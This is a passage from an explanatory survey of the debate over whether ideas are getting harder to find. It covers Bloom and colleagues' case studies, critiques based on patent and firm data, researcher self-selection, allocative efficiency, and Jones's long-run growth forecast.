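A β of 0.2 is low. Each doubling of density raised the number of researchers needed for the next doubling by only about 15 percent, but density doubled more than 20 times, so the increase compounded to about 18-fold.

### Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat

American yields per acre of corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year on average. Public and private research on these crops grew much faster. Bloom and colleagues found that between 1969 and 2009, the effective number of researchers working on better corn seed rose 23-fold and their research productivity fell 52-fold. Research productivity fell 19-fold for soybeans, 12-fold for wheat and about 4-fold for cotton.

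The decline in research productivity for corn shrinks from 52-fold to 12-fold if research on pesticides, herbicides and other crop protection is also counted, because that research started from a higher base and grew more slowly. For cotton, research productivity rises by 1.3 percent a year, the one clear exception to the pattern of decline. Crop protection probably belongs in the calculation, since weeds and insects reduce the yields that farmers record. This makes the lower estimates of β for crops more credible than the values of 6 or 7 that economists usually quote for corn and soybeans.

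Yields could also have suffered because farmers moved on to poorer land. Bui's (2025) seminar slides on the published version, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, summarise the reply that the acreage of some of these crops fell over the period, and that land quality would have had to decline implausibly fast to explain the results.

### New drugs and deaths from disease

Health research needs a different measure of output because life expectancy grows by a roughly constant number of years, not by a constant percentage. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950, and the record national life expectancy for women has risen by 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Bloom and colleagues therefore counted years of life saved. They calculated the years saved by progress against a disease by multiplying the share of deaths the disease causes, the years of life lost by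 someone who dies of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate.

Because spending data by disease were difficult to obtain, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses two other measures of research effort: the number of scientific publications about each disease and the number of those reporting clinical trials. The choice of measure makes a large difference for cancer as a whole. From 1975 to 2006, years of life saved per publication fell by a factor of only 1.2, while years saved per trial fell by a factor of 4.8. For breast cancer, the decline was 8-fold per publication and 23-fold per trial. For heart disease, between 1968 and 2011, it was 5-fold per publication and 25-fold per trial.

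Research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then dropped sharply for both cancer measures. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. Bloom and colleagues take the early rise as a sign that ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

These are the weakest of the case studies. Publications are an odd measure of effort, because scientists may publish more papers without doing more research. The cancer figures also rely on the share of patients who survive five years after diagnosis. Screening raises that share by finding tumours earlier, even when patients die no later, so the spread of screening could have exaggerated the gains of the 1980s and the fall that followed.

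American approvals of new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient not approved before) have shown little trend since 1970, while the pharmaceutical industry's research effort rose ninefold by 2014. Approvals per researcher fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, for an overall decline by a factor of five. Stricter rules on drug testing may explain part of the decline, since they raise the cost of each approval without making the underlying science harder.

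### Firms

Chips, crops and drugs might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also studied a wider sample of firms from Compustat, a database of the accounts of companies listed on American stock exchanges. They compared the growth of each firm's sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker with its research spending, averaging over decades.

Among the 469 firms tracked for three decades, research effort rose nearly fourfold and sales growth per researcher fell ninefold. Across all the samples and measures, research productivity fell by an average of about 9 percent a year, or 15-fold in 30 years. Individual firms varied widely. About 12 percent of the 469 raised their research productivity, and fewer than 5 percent kept it roughly constant.

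A 9 percent annual decline probably exaggerates how much harder ideas have become to find. Firms often list their shares when they are young and growing fast, and most slow down as they mature, even if ideas are just as plentiful. A firm can also grow by taking customers from a rival without inventing anything. The published paper adds a test on the US Census of Manufacturing, which covers both listed and unlisted firms. According to Bui, research productivity in the census data fell by 7.8 percent a year on the main measure.

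Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside America in 2020 and also found that ideas were getting harder to find, according to Nintil, a blog on science and technology. Clancy reviews the responses to Bloom and colleagues in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and finds considerable agreement that, measured in this way, constant research effort does not produce constant growth. Economists disagree much more about why, and about what the estimates of β mean.

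### Comparing the estimates of β

The table gives the estimates for the cases where output is a growth rate. For crops, the first figure includes only seed research, and the second adds crop protection. The last column is 2^β, the factor by which research effort must rise to sustain the same percentage growth after output doubles.

| Case | Annual change in research productivity | β | Effort needed after output doubles |
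|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Listed firms (sales, three decades) | −11.1% | 1.1 | 2 times |
| US economy | −5.1% | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Cotton | −3.4% / +1.3% | 2.5 / −0.9 | 6 times / half |
| Soybeans | −7.3% / −4.4% | 6.3 / 3.8 | 79 times / 14 times |
| Wheat | −6.1% / −3.3% | 6.8 / 3.7 | 111 times / 13 times |
| Corn | −9.9% / −6.2% | 7.2 / 4.5 | 147 times / 23 times |

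Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though β is far lower for chips. This is because chip density grew so much. It increased roughly three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. In the whole economy, TFP about tripled while research effort rose 23-fold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms kept adding researchers to work on chips because better chips were useful in so many industries and each extra researcher still achieved a great deal.

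Part of the spread in β comes from the choice of measure. Engineers could describe the same progress in chips by the width of a transistor instead of the number that fit in a given area. Halving the width quadruples the density, so width improves at half the rate, and β comes out at 0.4 instead of 0.2, even though the difficulty of chip research is the same. The values of β for transistors and bushels of corn are therefore not directly comparable, and an average over the case studies has no clear meaning.

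Predicting incomes requires the estimate of β for the whole economy, because income rises with TFP. With β at 3, the rounded value Jones uses, growth in knowledge of 2 percent a year falls halfway to a long-run rate of 1 percent in 14 years. With β at 0.2, the value for chips, it takes 203 years. If progress across the economy became as easy to sustain as progress in chips has been, the slowdown that semi-endogenous theory predicts would be too gradual to notice within a lifetime.

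### Easy ideas first, and the burden of knowledge

The case studies measure how fast research productivity falls but don't explain why. The simplest explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Plant breeders start with the most promising crosses, and drug companies start with the diseases and molecules they understand best. Each success leaves one fewer easy option and raises the standard for the next idea. A new painkiller, for example, has to be better than aspirin, which is cheap and works well.

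Another explanation is that people have to learn more and more before they can contribute. Wladawsky-Berger's (2018) commentary on the research cites a 2009 paper by the economist Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers can study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower part of the field and rely on collaborators for the rest. Either way, each new idea takes more researcher time.

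Benjamin Jones found that American inventors were first patenting at older ages, specialising more and working in larger teams. Specialisation and teamwork were greater in fields with more prior knowledge to learn, but age at first patent hardly differed between fields. His model accounts for this by assuming that people choose fields partly for income. Fewer people would enter a field that required many more years of study for the same reward, so entrants to fields with more to learn narrow their expertise instead of studying for longer.

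Each of these trends has other possible causes. Cheap travel and communication make large teams easier to organise. Scientists may start their independent careers later because they compete for a limited number of permanent posts. New theories and tools sometimes make old knowledge unnecessary, as when a programmer writes software without knowing how to design a processor.

Later starts can explain only a small part of the fall in research productivity. If researchers lost five years of a 35-year career to extra study, each would produce about 14 percent less, whereas the national figures show a 41-fold fall. If the burden of knowledge is large, most of it must come from specialisation and the drawbacks of working in teams, which are much harder to measure. It matters in practice whether this burden or the exhaustion of easy ideas is the larger cause, because better teaching, or machines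 that can hold a whole field in memory, could reduce only the burden.

### Why expect constant percentage gains?

In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, the Berkeley economist Brad DeLong agreed that ideas are getting harder to find by the measure Bloom and colleagues chose, but asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. A 2 percent gain today is a far larger amount of goods than a 2 percent gain in 1930, so it would be no surprise if it took more work.

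Bloom and colleagues concede part of this. They define an idea as a proportional improvement because growth models do, and they write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. The definition is better suited to testing fully endogenous theory than to answering the ordinary question of whether researchers achieve less than they used to.

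Measuring output in absolute amounts reverses the result for chips, so that research productivity rises instead of falling. Chip density has increased three-million-fold since 1971, while research effort has increased 18-fold, so each researcher now adds well over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip as in 1971.

DeLong's objection refutes the most famous example, but research productivity in the economy as a whole still falls when measured in absolute terms. If TFP roughly tripled while its percentage growth rate fell by a factor of 1.8, the yearly addition to TFP grew by about two thirds. Research effort grew 23-fold, so the addition per researcher fell about 14-fold. For corn, where yields rose by about 70 percent, the fall is about 30-fold counting only seed research and 7-fold with crop protection included. These figures are rough, but any β above 1 implies a fall in absolute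 terms.

### Errors in the data

The blogger Alexey Guzey and several co-authors criticised the paper's data and argued in particular against using TFP to measure innovation. Jones himself guesses that better allocation of workers, mainly due to declining discrimination against women and Black Americans, contributed 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points of yearly TFP growth since the 1950s. If so, ideas grew more slowly than TFP, and β for the economy is higher than 3.4. But if official statistics miss half a percentage point of growth every year, β falls to about 2.5.

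Neither correction brings β close to zero. Bloom and colleagues, as Bui explains, argue from the growth of research effort, which doubles every 10 to 15 years in most of their cases. For research productivity to have stayed constant, true growth would have to have doubled just as often without appearing in the statistics. In the national data, TFP growth would have had to rise from 2 percent in the 1930s to 46 percent by the 2000s. The main estimates for crops, chips and drugs do not use TFP, and they also show research productivity falling.

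The wage used to convert spending into researchers is also open to criticism, since a wage that rises too slowly overstates the growth of research effort. The manufacturing census provides a check because it records how many scientists firms employ. Using that headcount instead of spending, research productivity still fell by 6.0 percent a year.

Unrecorded research is a more serious problem. In the 1930s many inventions came from engineers and mechanics whose work wasn't counted as research, and much similar work now takes place in official research departments. Such a shift makes research effort appear to have grown more than it did. Jones suspects that statisticians still undercount research, for example by leaving out most of the work of starting a new firm. The undercount affects the trend only if its size has changed over time, and no one has good data on that.

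The choice of cases could also affect the results, since chips, corn and heart disease were all established fields when the data begin. Bui suggests gene editing and artificial intelligence as newer fields where research productivity may have been rising.

### Less able researchers

When a profession expands quickly, it may have to recruit people with less talent for the work. In research, this lowers average output per person even if ideas are no harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated how much of the decline in research productivity comes from this. They found that the share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s.

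Ekerdt and Wu inferred research ability from earnings because nobody can observe it directly. Surveys that follow the same graduates over time show who moves in and out of research. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers close to choosing another job are less able than the average researcher. Ekerdt and Wu combined this evidence with changes in the spread of earnings since 1960 in a model where people decide whether to go to university and then whether to become researchers.

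They estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because universities expanded. The share of graduates who became researchers fell, which slightly raised average ability. As support, they cite a study of Denmark by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, in which an expansion of doctoral places after 2002 coincided with a substantial drop in the average IQ of new doctoral students.

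Bloom and colleagues expected their method to account for this problem. Less able researchers earn less, so a given number of them should count as fewer effective researchers. But they divide research spending by the average income of graduates, and if the average graduate has also become less able, that income has risen more slowly than the pay of a graduate of constant ability. Suppose a laboratory grows from 100 to 200 researchers while the ability and pay of all graduates fall by half. Its spending and its effective research stay the same, yet dividing its spending by the lower wage gives twice as many effective researchers. Bloom and colleagues note this weakness in a footnote and report similar results when they divide by GDP per person instead. Since Ekerdt and Wu trace most of the lost ability to the growth of universities, the weakness may be larger than the footnote implies.

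Adjusting for researchers' ability matters more for growth forecasts than for the historical record. In a later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, Ekerdt and Wu conclude that research productivity, adjusted for ability, has fallen half as much as earlier studies found. Half of an 8-fold or 41-fold fall is still large. But the decline in researchers' average ability is temporary, because it stops once the share of people in research stops rising. Population growth does not lower average ability, since a larger population contains the same proportion of talented people. Removing the temporary effect lowers β, and Ekerdt and Wu calculate that this makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high in a broad class of semi-endogenous models. In Jones's 1995 model, the difference is half a percentage point a year.

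Their estimate of ability is less certain than a figure of 49 percent suggests. The surveys have followed individuals only since the early 1990s, so the estimate of the earlier decline depends on an assumed shape for the distribution of talent. The model also holds the distribution of talent in the population fixed, which ignores any gains from better schools or childhood health. Pay may be a poor measure of research ability, since many scientists accept lower salaries for work they like.

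### Separating λ from β

Even perfect data on steady growth could not identify β alone. When knowledge grows at a constant rate, β times the growth of knowledge equals λ times the growth of research effort, so the data determine only the ratio of β to λ. For chips, λ at 1 with β at 0.2 fits exactly as well as λ at 0.5 with β at 0.1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the available methods, from simple ratios of growth rates to full statistical models. To separate the two exponents, any method needs periods when research effort changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going, and such periods are rare. The national estimate is also based on only eight decades of growth rates, which vary widely from decade to decade, so β for the American economy could easily be 2 or 5 instead of 3.4.

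The ratio is enough for some purposes. Bloom, Jones and Van Reenen point out in their slides on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the required doubling time of research effort does not depend on λ. The long-run growth rate in semi-endogenous theory also depends only on the ratio, population growth and σ, the strength with which ideas raise output.

The separate values matter when research effort rises suddenly. If the number of chip researchers rose eightfold overnight, the growth rate of chip density would rise eightfold if λ were 1, but less than threefold if λ were one half. In most cases, research effort in the historical data grew by 4 to 8 percent a year, which is too gradual to distinguish between these two values of λ.

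## Firm and patent data on whether ideas or markets hold growth back

In their case studies, Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from the growth of crop yields, chip density or TFP rather than counting them directly, so anything that keeps an idea from raising output looks like a shortage of ideas. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, writing in Asterisk, imagines a case in which agricultural research produces better seeds every year but yields stagnate because farmers never hear of the seeds or find them too risky to plant. Anyone who compared yields with the number of plant breeders would wrongly conclude that breeding had become harder.

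Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents to measure ideas. They examine separately whether research spending still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth in the firms that own them. They object that the older method can fit any history of research and growth because economists can choose a different β for each industry and period. They thank Bloom and Jones for comments, but neither seems to have published a reply.

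### Matching patents to firms

The US Census Bureau keeps records of almost every private employer outside farming. Fort and colleagues linked these records to patents from 1977 to 2021 and matched 85 to 89 percent of American-owned patents. For research spending, they used government surveys of about 45,000 firms a year. These surveys over-represent large manufacturers, so they repeated the analysis with three other measures: the wages firms pay in research laboratories, in professional and management offices, and in total.

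A simple count gives a trivial patent the same weight as a great one, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents and citations from other firms' patents. The breakthrough measure, which Bryan Kelly and three co-authors published in 2021, gives a patent a high score if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it. Patents that score in the top 5 percent of all those since 1836 count as breakthroughs. Tadepalli lists the elevator, the typewriter, the telephone and frozen food among them. However, the calculation first subtracts the average score for each year, so a loss of novelty that affected all patents equally would not reduce the number of breakthroughs.

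### Patents from each dollar of research

Between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, research spending rose 2.9-fold after inflation. Patents per dollar rose by about half, and citations per dollar also increased. Breakthroughs per dollar rose sharply during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell steeply, but ended the period higher than they began.

An average can rise because a few new firms patent a lot, so Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. They estimated the elasticity of patents to research spending, meaning the percentage change in patents that goes with a 1 percent change in spending. It rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s, so a firm that doubled its research spending typically gained about 20 percent more patents in the earlier period and about 40 percent more in the later one. With the other measures of research effort,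 the elasticity was flat or rising in nearly every case.

Fort and colleagues then looked for a decline in patenting, common to all firms, that changes in each firm's research did not explain. This comes closest to a test of β, because the total stock of knowledge should affect every firm alike. They found a clear decline in only 2 of 18 versions of the calculation. One of the two is the most familiar version, which compares patents granted with research spending, and they accept that it gives some support to the view that patents have become harder to find. The rising elasticity may have contributed to this result, because when the line relating patents to spending gets steeper, its estimated starting point tends to fall.

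None of these estimates is causal. A promising discovery may lead a firm both to spend more on research and to file more patents. Fort and colleagues reply that this effect would have to grow stronger over time to produce a rising elasticity, which would be odd if ideas were running out.

Other researchers have found similar trends by different methods. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used the productivity of American factories instead of patents and found that the elasticity of a factory's TFP to its owner's research spending rose from 0.010 in 1977–1991 to 0.019 in 2008–2018. They got almost the same figures using spending predicted from research tax credits, which is less likely than actual spending to reflect a firm's own discoveries. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) used national patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and estimated that the productivity of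 research workers rose by about 1 percent a year, and they argue that laboratories are short of equipment rather than ideas.

### Why listed firms give a different answer

Publicly listed companies produced fewer patents per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start. Earlier studies had found a similar decline, which helped inspire the 1990s growth models in which ideas become harder to find.

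Listed companies in the Compustat database accounted for 63 percent of domestic US patents at the start of the period and 55 percent at the end, as more firms stayed private and patenting moved to smaller firms. Research can look less efficient than it is when a sample loses many of its inventors this way.

Studies of manufacturers have the same weakness. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s. By the 2010s, firms in software, telecommunications and data processing produced 37 percent of them. Bloom and colleagues' wider samples consisted of listed companies and manufacturers, so they missed much of this change. Sample choice explains only part of the disagreement, though, because citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose even among listed companies.

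### What a patent counts

Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate of productivity by research effort, whereas Fort and colleagues divide the number of new patents by research spending. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose that every patent adds the same fixed amount to knowledge. With λ at 1, the idea production function then gives:

patents per researcher = A^(1−β)

The number of new ideas per dollar of research rises as knowledge accumulates whenever β is below 1. A 50 percent rise in patents per dollar would be strong evidence against Bloom and colleagues' estimate that β is about 3 for the whole economy, but it would be compatible with a β of one half. At one half, growth would still fade if the number of researchers stayed constant, but more slowly than at 3.

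Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the number of new patents, not the growth rate of the total patent stock, but they report that this growth rate also rose over the period. For research productivity to stay constant as Bloom and colleagues define it, the growth rate would have had to rise in proportion to research effort, or almost threefold if inflation-adjusted spending is the right measure of effort.

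If a patent instead represents a fixed percentage improvement, the large increase in patenting should have made the economy grow faster, and something else must have cancelled the effect.

### Growth with and without patents

Fort and colleagues also found that when a firm's stock of patents grew by an extra 10 percentage points over five years, its sales per worker grew by an extra 1.2 points in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points in 2012–2017. If patents had become less useful, this relationship should have weakened.

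They also split the sales growth of patenting firms into the parts predicted by patents, employment and other factors. The table gives percentage points of growth over each five-year period. "Other" includes firms' age and size and any influence common to all firms. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Period | Total sales growth | Patents | Employment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
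| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Whole period | 70 | 19 | 26 | 25 |

Patents predict some growth in every period and about 27 percent of total growth. The "other" part turned negative after 2007, and Fort and colleagues conclude that influences unrelated to firms' own ideas have been holding growth back. But this part did not decline steadily. It was lowest in 1977–1982, and its peak in 1987–1992 is partly an artefact, because the Census Bureau first surveyed finance and property companies in 1992. The Great Recession also falls in the first of the two weak periods after 2007.

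In the patents column, patents contributed about as much to growth at the end as at the beginning, although research spending had nearly tripled. Research productivity therefore fell as Bloom and colleagues define it, which is growth divided by research effort.

Fort and colleagues offer several explanations. A firm's first patents count as a huge percentage increase and each later one as a smaller increase, so a single firm's growth rate has to decline as its patents accumulate. Breakthroughs come in bursts. The sales figures cover only business in the United States, but many American inventors now manufacture abroad.

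They put most weight on spillovers, the benefits that firms get from other firms' ideas. Because ideas are nonrival, spillovers could easily be larger than the benefits to the inventor, but the table includes them under "other". A fall in "other" might therefore mean that regulation or weak competition is holding firms back, that useful ideas spread less than they used to, or that new ideas are worth less to everyone but the inventor. The last would be a shortage of good ideas, and firm-level data of this kind cannot rule it out.

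### Gains at a rival's expense

A firm's patents can also raise its sales by taking customers from competitors, which adds little to national growth. Ando and colleagues think this has become more common. They estimate that the return on research in manufacturing rose from 8.8 percent in 1977–1991 to 23.5 percent in 2008–2018, assuming research loses 15 percent of its value each year. Firms should respond to such high returns with more research until the return falls to the cost of research. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research fell, so Ando and colleagues infer that firms must expect their inventions to become obsolete sooner. They give the example of VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program introduced in 1979, which soon faced more than 18 rivals and lost its lead to Lotus after 1983.

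According to a later abstract by Ando and colleagues, faster obsolescence reduces research's contribution to growth because firms accumulate useful knowledge more slowly. Laboratories could then get better at finding ideas without the economy growing faster. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, also treat knowledge as losing value over time. Using examples from agriculture, they doubt that productivity growth slowed because researchers became less productive.

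Ando and colleagues also argue that managers would surely have noticed if research productivity were falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, yet firms kept increasing their research budgets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a firm may sensibly spend more on harder research if the market for the result is growing, as Bloom and colleagues believe chipmakers did.

### Whether patents have got worse

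Many ideas never become patents, because firms keep them secret or the law does not protect them. The share that firms patent has also changed. Congress created a specialised appeals court for patents in 1982, and court decisions in the 1990s made software and business methods easier to patent. Fort and colleagues control for influences common to all firms in each period, so a legal change that affected all firms equally would not distort their elasticity, but it could still inflate the number of patents per dollar. A change that mainly helped software firms could affect both measures.

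*Beyond Patents*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that patents must be a poor measure of innovation because patenting soared and productivity growth did not. That conclusion follows only if innovation reliably raises productivity, which is the point in dispute.

The economist Aakash Kalyani argues in *The Creativity Decline* (2024) that productivity growth fell while patenting rose because patents became much less creative. Kalyani measures creativity by the share of two-word combinations in a patent that no earlier patent contains. In an earlier version of the paper, only creative patents were associated with clear gains in a firm's productivity and stock-market value. The St. Louis Fed's *The Innovation Puzzle* applies the measure to computer-related manufacturing, where creative patents increased by 70.1 percent in the 1980s and 1990s and then fell by 29.8 percent. Total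 patents rose throughout, while productivity growth slowed along with creative patenting.

Kalyani's measure might exaggerate the decline, since the stock of phrases that earlier inventors have used keeps growing. But breakthrough patents also fell sharply after the boom of the 1990s, so both measures show a decline in the period when productivity slowed. They differ mainly on the longer trend. Fort and colleagues can reply that if patents had become worse, the link between patents and growth should have weakened, and they did not find that it had.

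Researchers also disagree about whether patents have become less disruptive. A patent counts as disruptive if later inventors cite it without citing the work it was based on. Researchers at VUB, a university in Brussels, found that data errors explain part of the measured decline, according to the university's account of their critique in *Nature* (VUB, 2026). *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) argues that disruptiveness falls even in the critics' corrected models. The remaining decline may be weak evidence about growth, because a patent that improves an existing technology can be as valuable as one that replaces it.

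### Productive firms and market share

If ideas are as plentiful as ever, something else has to explain slow growth. A leading candidate is allocative efficiency, the extent to which workers and capital end up in the most productive firms. Suppose one firm produces $100,000 per worker and another $200,000, and each employs half the workforce. Average output is $150,000 per worker. If the more productive firm grows to employ three quarters of the workers, the average rises to $175,000, although neither firm has become more productive.

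Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2017), in *Declining Dynamism, Allocative Efficiency, and the Productivity Slowdown*, separated this effect from improvements within firms, using data on almost all American companies outside farming. The average firm's own productivity changed at about the same rate in 2004–2006 as in 1997–1999. The gains from workers moving to more productive firms and from new firms replacing old ones shrank, and this accounted for the slowdown.

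Decker and colleagues found that workers were still moving towards more productive firms, but that the gains from this were smaller than before. Tadepalli cites the study as evidence for a stronger claim, that less productive firms took market share from more productive ones.

The result also depends on how much weight larger firms get in the average. About 90 percent of firms have fewer than 20 workers, but they employ about a tenth of the workforce. When Decker and colleagues gave larger firms more weight, productivity growth within firms had slowed too. Growth also fell among the fastest-improving firms of every size, and most among the largest. They concluded that worse allocation is difficult to distinguish from technological stagnation, and did not identify a cause.

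Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues later found, in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), that differences in firms' fortunes had grown, but that firms' hiring responded less to their productivity. More productive firms had at least as many opportunities to expand, but made less use of them. A commentator for Equitable Growth asked whether the Great Recession might have distorted the figures for the years after 2000. That concern does not apply to the 2017 comparison, which ended in 2006.

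### Laggards that stop catching up

The economists Akcigit and Ates have proposed a different market failure. They study business dynamism, the process by which firms start, grow, shrink and close. Tadepalli reports that they compared several possible causes of the decline in dynamism: corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm, and the rate at which lagging firms catch up with industry leaders. In their model, slower catching up explained almost all of the decline. Akcigit, Ates and Chikis (2023), in *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape*, suggest that technology spreads less easily because established leaders hoard patents and other resources for innovation.

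Fort and colleagues found that firms with more than 10,000 workers produced about 70 percent of breakthrough patents in the 1970s, 59 percent in the 1990s and about 70 percent again by the end of the period, a pattern that may fit this account. They suggest that such firms may have become better at keeping competitors from using their ideas. Alternatively, the firms that invented successfully in the 1990s may simply have grown large.

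Tadepalli argues from these findings that firms still invent as much as before, but the economy benefits less because inventive firms fail to win customers. As further evidence, he notes that the average patent now adds less to its owner's stock-market value, according to the 2025 version of Fort and colleagues' paper. But this measure exists only for listed companies, which are a poor guide to American invention as a whole, and one would also expect the value to fall if patents had become less creative.

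The two market failures are harder to combine than Tadepalli suggests. Decker and colleagues describe productive firms that expand too little, while in Akcigit and Ates's model, less productive firms learn too little from more productive leaders. The remedies could conflict. Weaker patents might help less productive firms catch up, but would also reduce the reward for inventing. If leaders without close rivals have less reason to innovate, as Akcigit and colleagues' work implies, weak competition would also reduce the supply of ideas.

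### How much a market brake could explain

A rough calculation shows how much markets would have to reduce growth to explain the data on their own. If β is zero and λ is 1, growth rises in proportion to research. TFP grew by 0.6 percent a year between 1973 and 1995. With 2.9 times as much research, it should later have grown by about 1.7 percent a year, but between 2005 and 2015 it grew by only 0.4 percent. Markets would have had to reduce annual growth by 1.3 percentage points, about twice the slowdown that began around 2004. If λ is one half, expected growth is only 1 percent, and markets would have had to reduce it by 0.6 points. This is easier to believe, though it still attributes all of that slowdown to markets.

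Weaker markets may account for part of the poor growth since 2000, but they cannot explain why research effort had to multiply for decades before that. Most measures of business dynamism have fallen only since the 1980s, whereas Bloom and colleagues' national figures imply that research productivity had already dropped about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s.

If markets are the main problem, governments may be able to raise growth by making it easier to start firms, change jobs or use existing technology. Tadepalli wants people who study how to speed up progress to pay as much attention to competition as to laboratories. However, such reforms would raise output without permanently raising its growth rate, because the gains from better allocation stop once workers and capital have moved to the best firms.

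*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, which employs Goldschlag, argues that even millions of AI researchers might not produce a productivity boom if slow diffusion, an ageing population or regulation limits growth. Fort and colleagues' estimates only partly support this. Their equations subtract the drag common to all firms from the growth that patents bring, rather than making each patent less effective, so more patents would still mean more growth for the firms that own them. But if the drag comes from weaker spillovers, each idea benefits fewer other firms, and the economy as a whole would gain less from many new ideas than it once did.

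## How far growth could fall as education, research and population level off

In semi-endogenous theory, growth slows once research effort stops rising. How far it falls depends on how much past growth came from changes that cannot continue. Jones estimated this for the United States by splitting the growth of income per person since the 1950s, about 2 percent a year, into its sources. His accounting treats income per person as a product of five terms:

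income per person = capital × schooling × share of people in work × allocation × ideas

The capital term depends on the ratio of capital to output. Both have grown at about the same rate since 1950, so it contributes nothing. The allocation term equals 1 when no rearrangement of people and machines could raise output, and is lower otherwise. In steady growth, the ideas term follows the number of researchers:

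growth of ideas = γ × (growth of the research share + growth of the workforce)

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | A whole lifetime in school |
| More people in work | 0.2 | The whole population |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | No misallocation left |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The whole workforce |
| Population growth | 0.3 | None in the model |
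| Total | 2.0 | |

Average schooling rose by slightly less than a year per decade through the twentieth century. Economists usually estimate that an extra year makes a worker 5 to 7 percent more productive, so schooling added about half a percentage point to growth each year. The share of Americans in work rose from about 55 percent in 1950 to about 62 percent, mainly because more women took paid jobs, and this added another 0.2 points. That leaves 1.3 points for TFP. Jones expresses TFP growth as the increase in labour that would raise output by the same amount. With a capital share of one third, his 1.3 percent corresponds to about 0.9 percent in the more common measure that Gordon uses.

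He bases his figure of 0.3 points for better allocation on declining discrimination, and he considers the figure very uncertain. One study he cites found that allocation within American manufacturing had worsened, though measurement error may explain most of that result.

The remaining 1.0 point comes from ideas. Jones divided it between the research share and population by assumption rather than measurement. He set γ to one third, the value implied by β = 3 when λ and σ equal 1, and assumed that the workforce grew by 1 percent a year. Population growth then accounts for a third of a point. The other two thirds must come from the research share, which implies that it grew by 2 percent a year. A different γ would change this split but not the total.

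### The 0.3 percent forecast

Every source of growth except population growth has a ceiling, and schooling seems closest to reaching it. Americans born in the 1880s spent about 7 years in school, and those born in the 1970s almost 14. Life expectancy rose proportionally much less, so schooling took up a growing part of people's lives. Later cohorts seem to have had slightly less than 14 years. About 85 percent of young people finish high school and about a third finish a four-year college degree, and these shares have changed little since the 1990s. The workforce's average years of schooling can still rise for a while as older, less educated people retire.

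Once the temporary sources stop, only γn remains:

long-run growth = 1/3 × 1 percent ≈ 0.3 percent a year

Incomes would then double about every 210 years instead of every 35, which would be much closer to stagnation than anything the United States has experienced since 1870.

Jones mentions several reasons the forecast could be too low. Earlier generations may have learned on the job what later ones learned in school, so total learning would have risen less than schooling did. Misallocation may still have a long way to fall. The research share might turn out not to have risen if statisticians could count research properly. This last possibility matters most because it would change γ.

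### How fast growth would fall

Schooling, employment and allocation add to growth only while they are improving. If all three stopped improving tomorrow, growth would drop from 2 percent to 1 percent at once. A rise in the research share has a longer effect, because growth in ideas fades gradually after the share stops rising. The time that growth takes to fall halfway to its long-run rate is:

years = ln(1 + long-run rate / initial rate) ÷ (β × long-run rate)

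Jones applied this formula to four values of β, assuming that knowledge eventually grows by 1 percent a year. The last column, which is not in his table, gives the growth in research effort needed to sustain that 1 percent when λ is 1.

| β | Years to fall halfway from 2% | Years to fall halfway from 4% | Yearly growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 | 112 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 41 | 22 | 1% |
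| 3 | 14 | 7 | 3% |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 5% |

The rows therefore describe economies with very different amounts of research. At a β of 0.2, research effort needs to grow only 0.2 percent a year to sustain 1 percent growth. If it grew 1 percent a year, as in the forecast, long-run growth would be 5 percent and there would be no slowdown. The 203 years in the first row cannot be combined with the forecast of 0.3 percent, because that forecast assumes a β of about 3.

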